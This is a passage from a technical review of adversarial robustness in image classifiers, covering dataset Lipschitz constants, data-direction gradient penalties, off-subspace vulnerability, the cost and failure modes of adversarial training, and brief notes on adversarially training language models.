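Two training images with different labels force a classifier to change its output somewhere between them, and the closer the images are, the steeper the change must be. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, use this to define a Lipschitz constant for the dataset itself:

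K = the largest value of ‖c(x₁) − c(x₂)‖∞ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ over all pairs of training inputs with different labels,

where c(x) is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The numerator is always 1, so K is one divided by the l2 distance between the closest two images with different labels. The table gives their constants and the distances that follow from them.

| Training set | K | Distance between closest pair | Half that distance |
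|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.417 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.626 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.364 | 2.75 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.245 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The CIFAR-100 figure leaves out several duplicate images with different labels, because no finite K would fit them. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 who starts from a CIFAR-10 training image cannot get halfway to an image of another class.

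A classifier with such a gentle slope does exist. Finlay and colleagues cite a theorem that Valentine proved in 1945: a function known only at the training points extends to the whole input space without any increase in its Lipschitz constant, if the norms are suitable. The l2 norm on inputs and the l-infinity norm on outputs are suitable, and in that case there is an explicit formula for each class j:

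f_j(x) = the minimum over training points xᵢ of c_j(xᵢ) + K‖x − xᵢ‖₂.

Each term changes by at most K per unit of distance, so the minimum of the terms does too. At a training point xᵢ, the i-th term equals the correct value c_j(xᵢ). No other term is smaller, because the labels of two points never differ by more than K times their distance. On CIFAR-10 the resulting classifier keeps its prediction at every training image under any change of l2 length below 1/(2 × 0.364) ≈ 1.37. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy on new images, and Finlay and colleagues point out that a given network architecture may be unable to represent the function.

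Finlay and colleagues measured the steepness of trained networks by computing the norm of the Jacobian at every CIFAR-10 test image. The largest value for an undefended 34-layer network was 13.70, which is 38 times the dataset's Lipschitz constant. For a version that combined adversarial training, a Lipschitz penalty and an extra output layer, it was 1.32. Both figures are lower bounds on the networks' true Lipschitz constants, because a network can be steeper between the test images. The largest value for the corresponding CIFAR-100 network was only 0.35, below the 1.245 needed to fit the whole training set, so either the network does not fit the closest pairs of training images or it is steeper somewhere away from the test images.

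So a classifier needs only a gentle slope to fit the data, and only along the lines between classes. A trained network's excess slope can point in any direction, but a data-direction penalty reduces only the part along those lines, where the classifier needs some slope anyway.

### A worked example with two axes

The earlier two-dimensional data have variance 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.0001 along the vertical. If the input gradient at the mean is g = (0.1, 5), the data-direction penalty averaged over partners, gᵀSg, is 0.0125, while the full squared norm is 25.01. An l2 attack of size 0.5 still raises the loss by about 2.5 to first order, which would reduce a correct-class probability of 90% to about 7%.

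Training on the penalty would do little to correct this. The derivative of gᵀSg with respect to g is 2Sg = (0.2, 0.001), so the penalty pushes the vertical slope towards zero 200 times more weakly than the horizontal slope, although the vertical slope is 50 times larger. The derivative of the full penalty is (0.2, 10).

These figures use unscaled directions. Scaling each direction to length one helps in this example, because the few partners almost directly above or below x then count as much as distant ones. If the data are Gaussian, the average weight on the squared vertical slope rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0099, and the penalty rises to about 0.26. The benefit shrinks when the data have more wide axes. With ten wide axes and one narrow one, partners close to x are so rare that the narrow axis gets only about 0.000125 times the weight of a wide one.

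### Slopes that training never changes

The example assumes a steep slope in a direction where the data hardly vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that ordinary training leaves such slopes in an extreme case, where the data do not vary at all in some directions. All their training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, with ℓ dimensions left over at right angles to it. The network has two layers and m hidden neurons:

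N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x).

The weights in each wᵢ start as independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent trains the wᵢ to separate two classes with the logistic loss, using either the full training set or batches.

Take any input x₀ in P, and let k be the number of neurons active there, meaning those with wᵢ · x₀ ≥ 0. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the network's input gradient at right angles to P has length at least

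√(kℓ/(2md)).

If half the neurons are active and ℓ is close to d, this is about 0.5.

The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a linear combination of training inputs. Every update therefore lies in P, and the component of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its random initial value. The input gradient at x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active neurons. Its component orthogonal to P is a sum of k random vectors whose coordinates each have variance 1/(md), so its squared length is about kℓ/(md), and with high probability at least half that.

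The same argument applies to a network trained with a data-direction penalty. If x and its partner x′ lie in P, the direction v and every point at which the penalty evaluates the loss also lie in P. The penalty's updates therefore lie in P too, so the components of the weights outside P keep their initial values. The lower bound would still hold even if training removed the slope along every data direction, where k is the number of neurons active after training. The full gradient penalty does change these components, because its update to wᵢ includes a multiple of g, which has a component outside P. A penalty along random noise directions also changes them.

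A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation outside P that flips the prediction. It raises the inputs of neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction and lowers the inputs of those that support it. Apart from its sign, its direction is the same for every input. If k′ is the number of active opposing neurons, its length is at most

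8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

This second theorem is weak at realistic sizes. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the span of those 216, d would be 3,072 and ℓ 2,856. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which in this case allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this width condition as a limitation of their proof technique. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the bound on the perturbation is about 47 times the network's output, while no CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length above 55. The theorem shows how off-subspace attacks can arise, but not that they are small for networks of practical size.

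Melamed and colleagues offer two remedies that shrink the untrained weights, which are smaller random initial weights and L2 regularisation (weight decay). L2 regularisation multiplies the untrained weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ the regularisation strength. They aim for a gradient outside P no longer than 1/√d, which requires the weights to shrink to 1/√(2d) of their initial size. For d = 3,072, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this takes plain gradient descent about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128.

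They tested the first remedy, smaller initial weights, on a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. PGD then needed larger perturbations to fool the network, both when it was unrestricted and when it had to stay outside the data subspace. When it had to stay inside the subspace, the smaller weights made almost no difference. A data-direction penalty acts only inside the subspace, so it could complement smaller initial weights, but this experiment did not combine them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that in deep networks, reducing all the initial weights makes the signal vanish and prevents training, which limits this remedy.

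### The gap between pixels and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that untrained weights are the main cause of off-manifold attacks. If training continues to convergence, the trained weights grow without limit while the untrained weights stay the same, so the untrained weights' share of the output shrinks towards zero. In their own model, the network remains vulnerable even at convergence. The data form clusters, and each observation is a low-dimensional signal placed in a high-dimensional space, plus a random offset shared by its cluster and a little noise. A two-layer ReLU network learns to use the offsets because they help separate the clusters, and this makes it sensitive to directions outside the signal space.

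They prove that as the number of extra dimensions grows, the l-infinity size of a successful off-manifold perturbation can shrink towards zero, because an attacker can spread the same l2 length over more coordinates. The l2 length itself levels off. Perturbations inside the signal space also succeed at a comparable l2 length, so in this model an l2 attacker gains little by leaving that space.

In this model, the attack relies more on directions between training points than the term "off-manifold" suggests. The attack direction in the proof is the sum of the cluster offsets in one class minus the sum in the other, keeping only the part outside the signal space. If both classes have the same number of clusters, this is a sum of differences between offsets. Those differences are part of the directions that join examples from different clusters, so a penalty along such directions would act on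 at least some of the slope that the attack uses. Directions between examples from the same cluster don't contain these differences, because the shared offset cancels.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders of increasing width to MNIST images. The borders leave the distances between images unchanged, and every data direction is zero on the border pixels, but a convolutional network became easier to fool as the borders widened. In another experiment, they resized photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels per side. One estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary locally, rose only from 21 to 23, while robustness to l-infinity attacks fell. Part of that fall is expected, because a fixed l-infinity budget allows a larger total change when there are more pixels.

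The directions that a data-direction penalty covers depend on more than the data's local dimension. Haldar and colleagues' estimates of that dimension for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32, but capturing 90% of the dataset's variance takes 98 principal components. The data therefore curve through many more dimensions than they occupy near any one image, and a line from an image to a distant training point cuts across the curve. If the data lie on a circle, for example, then on average half of the squared length of a line from one point to another is perpendicular to the circle at the first point. Data directions can thus cover some directions that are locally off-manifold. Melamed and colleagues' theorem applies only to flat subspaces, and they leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

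### Features with little variance

Removing redundant dimensions with principal component analysis does not make networks robust in practice, so those dimensions can't be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) propose that networks remain vulnerable because they learn low-variance features slowly. For example, most birds have longer wings than most insects, but the ranges overlap, so a classifier has to check for a beak in doubtful cases. Wing length varies a lot, while the presence of a beak varies little. The curvature of the logistic loss is much greater for the weight on a high-variance feature, and the greatest curvature limits the step size for all the weights. If the high- and low-variance features have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, learning the low-variance feature takes on the order of (σ₁/σ₂)²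 times as many steps, which is 10,000 times for the variances in the two-axis example. The loss soon falls to a level set by the overlap, and training appears to have finished while the decision boundary still passes close to many inputs.

The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer networks without activation functions, with each class spread evenly over a box. To test the idea on images, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for far longer than usual, up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, a network reached about 60% robust accuracy under PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation showed no such gain. The 60% figure needs confirmation from stronger attacks, because training for so long at almost zero loss can cause gradient masking.

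Another problem with data directions is that a slope along a narrow feature adds very little to the penalty. Suppose a linear classifier has score w · x and, for simplicity, that the penalty acts on this score. Within each class, the two features have variances 1 and 0.0001. The class means differ by Δ = (2, 0.02), which is two standard deviations on each axis. The scores of the two means must differ by 1, so w · Δ = 1.

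- The data-direction penalty wᵀSw is smallest when w is proportional to S⁻¹Δ = (2, 200), which gives w = (0.25, 25).
- The full penalty ‖w‖₂² is smallest when w is proportional to Δ itself, which gives w ≈ (0.5, 0.005).

With the decision boundary halfway between the means, an attacker who starts at a class mean has to change the score by 0.5. This takes an l2 perturbation of 0.02 against the first classifier and 1.0 against the second. The data-direction penalty therefore selects the classifier that can be attacked with a perturbation one-fiftieth the size. This classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which measures the separation between classes in standard deviations, whereas an attacker's budget is in pixel units. Drawing partners from both classes gives the same w, because the extra term in the covariance depends only on w · Δ, which is fixed.

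The bias towards narrow features would do no harm if the distance between the classes along the narrow axis were large compared with the attack budget. The penalty would then push the network towards a feature that gradient descent learns too slowly.

### Where measured perturbations point

In the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) measured how much of a typical adversarial perturbation lies along directions of high variance. Mouton tested twelve ordinary convolutional networks, three for each of four image-classification tasks: two versions of CIFAR-10, the larger CINIC-10, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton used an iterative attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, then expressed the change from the image to that point in terms of the principal components of the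 training data.

The top principal components, which hold about 70% of the variance, accounted for less than about 1% of the perturbation. The lowest components, which hold 1% of the variance, accounted for 40% to 80% of it, depending on the network and the task. The components in between accounted for the rest and contributed the most per component. When a data-direction penalty is averaged over the training points with which each point can be paired, it weights directions in proportion to their variance, so about 70% of its weight goes to directions that these attacks barely use.

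Mouton calculated these percentages by adding up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which favours large groups of small ones. For example, 2,500 coefficients of size 0.1 and 250 of size 1 have equal totals, but the 2,500 small ones hold only 9% of the squared length. The top group also contains few components (fewer than 98 of the 3,072 on CIFAR-10), so even a perturbation in a random direction would have little of its length there. The measurement shows that attacks do not favour the directions in which data vary most, but not that they avoid them.

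That still weakens the case for penalising gradients along data directions. Goodfellow suggested in a lecture that adversarial perturbations point towards the centre of another class, which would suit such a penalty. Mouton notes that perturbations of this kind would lie along directions of high variance, but the ones measured on the twelve networks did not. All twelve networks were undefended. A data-direction penalty would make a network flatter along the top components, giving an attacker even less reason to use them.

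### Why slopes add up as images get larger

Images have thousands of narrow directions, and an l-infinity attacker can use them all at once, so the combined effect can be large even if the slope along each one is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron connected to all d pixels. Standard initialisation gives its weights a variance of 1/d, which keeps the size of its output steady as d grows, so a typical weight is about 1/√d. The l1 norm of the gradient is then about d × 1/√d = √d, and an l-infinity attack of size ε changes the output by about ε√d. For an attack to have the same effect at every image size, the weights would have to shrink like 1/d.

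They prove that the l1 norm of the loss gradient grows in the same way in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth, but only for the random weights at the start of training. The proof does not cover residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but gradient norms and vulnerability grew with √d. PGD training weakened this growth and, at high strength, removed it.

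Enlarging the images to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels gives each image 196,608 values, but the images still vary in at most 3,072 directions. If an attack on the single neuron moves all 64 copies of an original pixel together, its effect depends on the sum of their 64 weights. This sum has variance 64/196,608 = 1/3,072, the same as one weight at the original size, so enlarging the images does not strengthen this attack. An attack that can move each copy separately becomes √64 = 8 times as strong. In this example, the whole increase comes from giving copies of the same pixel different values, which never happens in the data.

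Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also observed that, during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to √d. This problem affects every penalty measured at training points.

### Directions taken from the network

Adversarial training does not depend on how the data vary, because it finds its directions by searching the network. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) describes what this training penalises. An attacker may try to move the vector of class scores f as far as possible by maximising ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Where a ReLU network is linear, the difference is Jδ, with J the Jacobian of the scores at x. The maximum is then ε times the operator norm of J, the greatest factor by which J stretches any vector.

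PGD finds this maximum. The gradient of ½‖Jδ‖₂² with respect to δ is JᵀJδ, so a very large step followed by projection back to length ε gives

δ ← ε · JᵀJδ / ‖JᵀJδ‖₂.

This is the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each step multiplies the part of δ along each singular vector of J by the square of the corresponding singular value, so δ soon points mostly in the direction that J stretches most. Adversarial training with this loss is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the operator norm of J at each training point. The network determines the direction in which the penalty measures the slope at these points. A similar equivalence holds for other lp attacks, with the operator norm that matches the attacker's norm.

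The exact equivalence applies to networks of any depth and does not require the data to lie in a subspace. It requires an attack small enough for its whole budget to fit inside one linear region, steps of unlimited size, and a loss that compares the scores before and after the attack. Ordinary budgets can cross many linear regions, and standard adversarial training compares the attacked scores with the label.

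In the two-axis example, the power method leaves a data direction in one step. The horizontal starting direction (1, 0) is close to the direction of almost every partner, and the squared slope of the loss along it is 0.01. Because the loss is a single output, JᵀJ is ggᵀ and one step gives g(g · δ), which is proportional to (0.1, 5). The squared slope along this nearly vertical direction is 25.01, the full penalty. Unless the starting direction is exactly at right angles to g, one step ends along g or directly opposite it, so the choice of partner no longer matters.

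## What adversarial training costs and what it achieves

Adversarial training takes several times longer than standard training because it searches the network for steep directions, and it produces networks that classify ordinary images less accurately. A faster method is worth using if it reaches similar robust accuracy.

### Time per training step

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small convolutional network on MNIST, using one graphics card. An epoch (one pass through the training set) took about 5.4 + 2.65k seconds with k PGD steps, where 5.4 seconds is the time for standard training. PGD-7 training therefore takes about 4.4 times as long as standard training, PGD-10 about six times, and PGD-40, the usual choice for MNIST, about 20 times.

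Each PGD step added about half the time of a standard epoch, less than the two thirds estimated by counting matrix products. The difference may come from work such as loading data, which a PGD step does not repeat. Finlay and Oberman's timings for PGD-7 are closer to the estimate.

### Clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images, but seldom give the clean accuracy of a comparable network without adversarial training. Bunzel worked out the gap between the two accuracies for all 186 models. The table gives average accuracies in percent and average gaps in percentage points. The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

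| Setting | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

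The gap to the best standard model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since that model usually has a stronger architecture. The gap within one architecture is a better measure, but it may understate the loss. Some of the robust models were trained on extra images that their standard counterparts were not, and for ImageNet Bunzel took the standard accuracies from an older training recipe. Among the ten most robust models in each setting, the gap to the best standard model shrinks to 5.85 points for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm but is still 13.06 points for ImageNet.

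### The strongest models

In Bunzel's survey, which covers models published up to 2024, the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The model is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network, with an added step called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in its internal features. On ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy, 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

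Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack and budget, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%. Their largest network, ViT-L/2, has about as many parameters as the previous leader, WideResNet-70-16. They trained with ten attack steps using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for clean and attacked images. Their result is 0.31 points below the highest one, a gap of 31 test images.

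Most of the training images were synthetic. Wu and colleagues used 50 million images generated by a diffusion model and tested their effect on a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2. When trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, this network had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and an accuracy of 56.85% under the PGD-40 attack. When nine tenths of the images were synthetic, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The extra data added about 17 points of robust accuracy, so a fair comparison between two defences has to train both on the same data.

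Larger models and longer training helped less. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's accelerator chips. At the reported speeds, ViT-B/2 needed about 2.6 hours for 2,000 epochs and ViT-L/2 needed about 43 hours for 10,000 epochs, if an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. This sixteenfold increase in compute raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

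Bartoldson and others had already measured how robustness grows with scale by training WideResNets on large synthetic datasets. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. Part of the shortfall came from attacked images that no longer clearly showed their original class, so people misclassified them too. Better synthetic images made the training more efficient. The best results above are still about 15 points below that ceiling. If every further sixteenfold increase in compute added the same 3.7 points, closing the gap would take about four such increases, or roughly 65,000 times as much compute. This is a crude extrapolation from two models, but it suggests that compute alone will not close the gap soon.

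Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 ImageNet classifiers against changes such as geometric masks and artistic renderings. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by 13.4 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2. Because these attacks do not use the network's gradients or limit the size of the change to a budget ε, the results do not extend the CIFAR-10 scaling law.

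*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a classifier to networks that have already had adversarial training. The classifier compares an image's internal features with class averages, and the paper reports higher robustness after brief fine-tuning. The classifier's output can jump abruptly, which obstructs gradient-based attacks, so Wang also attacked it through substitute models. The gain still needs independent confirmation.

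### Sharing a backward pass, and taking one step

Shafahi and others proposed free adversarial training in 2019. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, summarise its central idea, which is that one backward pass can supply the gradient for the attack and the gradient for the weights at the same time. The method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs x and add the current perturbation δ.
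2. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ to get both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
4. Repeat the first three steps m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes about the same as in standard training. The drawbacks are that the attack is always one weight update out of date and the network trains on the same images several times in a row.

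Wong and others returned to single-step attacks in 2020 and added a random start. Each training step draws a random δ within the budget, computes the input gradient at x + δ, moves δ by one signed step, clips it to the budget, and trains on x + δ. This takes the same number of passes as FGSM training on attacked inputs. In Johnson and Rim's timings, an epoch with one attack step took 7.8 seconds, 1.4 times as long as standard training. A later variant, N-FGSM, uses larger random starts and leaves out the clipping.

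At moderate budgets, single-step training gives nearly as much robustness as multi-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM with PGD-10 training on CIFAR-100, using a small residual network. It also includes N-AAER, which adds a penalty on "abnormal" adversarial examples, those with a lower loss than the clean image. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

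| l-infinity budget | N-FGSM | N-AAER | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68 | 22.93 | 23.78 |
| 12/255 | 14.57 | 14.73 | 15.61 |
| 16/255 | 10.30 | 10.35 | 10.93 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 4.13 |

At perturbation sizes up to 16/255, N-FGSM stays within 1.1 points of PGD-10. A data-direction penalty takes at least as much compute, so it would have to match these results to be worth using.

### Catastrophic overfitting

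The zero in the last row is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against the FGSM attack used in training stayed high, so the collapse was not visible in the training loop.

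Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. In the 100 batches around the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack had stopped finding harmful directions. After the collapse, PGD-10 still broke the network, but accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so someone testing with only a few attack steps would have concluded that the defence had improved.

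Once the collapse has happened, training does little to reverse it. Pan evaluated the model at points along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal to return to the robust weights.

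To examine the shape of the loss after a collapse, Teymourian and colleagues took a network trained at a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller change should be easier to withstand. With steps against the gradient, accuracy was instead high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. Training had lowered the loss near where its own attack landed but left it high closer to the image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and trace it to attacks that vary too little in size and direction.

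A data-direction penalty computed by finite differences has a similar weakness, because it compares the loss at only two points, a fixed distance h apart. Pairing each training point with different partners would vary the direction but not the distance, and the penalty does not restrain the loss beyond h.

### Two repairs

One way to prevent the collapse is to adjust the attack as the loss becomes more curved. Teymourian and colleagues measure curvature with PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradients at the start and the end of the attack step. Single-step training already computes the first gradient, and the backward pass for the weight update also produces the second if it continues to the input layer.

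A first-order expansion of the gradient shows how PertAlign depends on curvature. A step of size α along v changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv, where H is the Hessian. Let c be the length of the component of Hv perpendicular to g, divided by ‖g‖₂. For small α, the gradient turns by an angle of about αc, so PertAlign is about 1 − α²c²/2. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. GradAlign, an older measure, began to fall at the same point as PertAlign but takes more computation.

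SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues build on this idea, works as follows:

1. Draw a random start η within the budget and compute the input gradient g at x + η.
2. For each pixel, draw a step size at random between 0 and a current maximum α*.
3. Move each pixel by its own step size in the direction of the sign of g, and reset any value outside the valid pixel range.
4. Run a forward and a backward pass at the new point. Update the weights, and keep the new input gradient g′.
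5. Compute the ratio sign(g) · g′/‖g‖₁ and add it to a running average r.
6. Set α* to α₀/(1 − r), where α₀ is a base step size, but never above a fixed limit. If r reaches 1, use the limit.

The ratio r in step 5 is the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. As the loss gets closer to linear, r approaches 1 and α* grows to its limit. If the slope halves after a step of size α₀, then r = 0.5 and the formula gives 2α₀, which is where a quadratic loss would peak. SORA therefore aims near the estimated peak rather than past it. The random step sizes keep the network from adapting to a single distance.

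Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting and matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier single-step methods. They used the same hyperparameters for every dataset and architecture. SORA needs no more passes than single-step training with a random start.

Pan's repair changes the weights instead of the attack. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen too far below its best value. The reset is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a different training loss, which includes the squared difference between the class scores for the clean and attacked images. Pan describes this term as a finite-difference estimate of the directional derivative along the attack,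 so it is a directional penalty whose direction comes from a one-step search.

When this directional penalty was the only term linking clean and attacked scores, training was stable, but the networks were less robust than those trained with the best fast methods. Adding a second penalty, which treats the score differences of a whole batch as one matrix, made the networks more robust, but half of the CIFAR-10 runs then collapsed. Resetting the weights prevented every collapse. The final method reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure was 0.25 points above that of a multi-step method that needs roughly twice the computation. However, Pan took the rival methods' results from an existing benchmark instead of retraining them.

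Pan also found that the directional penalty destroyed robustness when it measured the difference from the attack's random start instead of from the clean image. Training then apparently flattened only the gradient that the attack used. The point-slope version of the data-direction penalty starts at the clean image and takes its direction from the training set, which avoids this particular feedback between the penalty and the attack.

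### Language models

In language models the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker has to search through discrete replacements instead of following a gradient. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for these models, runs such a search, which takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes for each adversarial example. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, with ten forward and ten backward passes. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,567.8, partly because their batches were a quarter of the size, and by their count the whole training took 299 times less computation. The trained models withstood token-based attacks much better than before, although the tests used only 40 harmful requests. Canale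 (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on adversarially trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For spam detection, the compute needed to bring one attack's success rate down to 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The smaller models had trained for more rounds than the larger ones, which may have made the exponent too low. Classifiers trained against a weaker attack never reached the target at any size, so training against an attack that uses little compute does not always protect against one that uses more.

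### A penalty along directions taken from the activation pattern

Johnson and Rim remove the search completely and take a small set of directions from the network's activations. Their experiment is a close test of whether restraining the network along a few directions can replace adversarial training, although those directions do not come from the data.

If a ReLU layer has input z, and v is the unit vector along the negative part of z, the layer's output is

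ReLU(z) = z − v(v · z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where I is the identity matrix. Johnson and Rim derive this from Householder reflections, which flip a vector across a plane, and call the resulting formula the low-rank Householder expansion. For a network with L weight matrices, leaving out the constant terms, it reads

f(x) = W_L(I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ)W_{L−1} … (I − v₁v₁ᵀ)W₁x.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term without any v, which is a purely linear network. Every other term depends on x only through a dot product with one of the vectors

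ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀv_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to L − 1.

If the v's stay fixed, the nonlinear part of the network therefore responds to at most L − 1 input directions. The MNIST network in the experiment has seven ReLU layers once its max-pooling layers (which keep the largest value in each small patch) are rewritten in an exactly equivalent form, so its nonlinear part responds to at most seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

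However, the v's change as soon as the input moves. For example, if a layer has two units and z = (−1, −1), both are off. A small move to (−0.9, −1.1) leaves both off and the output at zero, but the formula with the old v gives (0.1, −0.1). The expansion is exact at x but does not give the correct slope there, so the case for its directions rests on experiments.

Johnson and Rim tested the directions on an undefended network. With perturbations limited to 10% of each image's l2 norm, AutoAttack flipped the predictions for 28.01% of the test images. Removing the seven directions from these perturbations cut the figure to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The seven directions therefore matter to the attacks, but the test does not show that the perturbations lie mostly along them. Removing seven random directions takes away only about 0.9% of a typical perturbation's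 squared norm, yet it stopped about one in eleven of the successful attacks, so many of them had barely succeeded. Moving images along one of the seven directions at a time, by up to three times the budget, flipped the predictions for 7.79% of images, against 1.88% for random directions.

The training penalty does not move the input at all. It acts on the class scores:

1. At each ReLU layer, compute the difference between the layer's output and its input.
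2. Pass this difference through the remaining layers with their activations left out. The result, φ_ℓ, is a vector of changes to the class scores.
3. Multiply φ_ℓ by a random number between −1 and 1 and add it to the network's actual scores.
4. Penalise the cross-entropy between the altered scores and the network's original prediction, and sum over the layers.

Training with this penalty took 12.7 seconds per epoch, equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps by the timing formula above. This makes it slower than single-step training, slightly faster than PGD-3 and 8.7 times faster than PGD-40. The penalty also takes longer to compute in deeper networks, because the computation in the forward pass grows in proportion to the number of layers.

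The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent. The l2 budgets are fractions of each image's l2 norm, which averages about 9.2. Both PGD networks were trained with an l2 budget of 0.075.

| Budget | No defence | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| l2, 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| l2, 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
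| l2, 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| l2, 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
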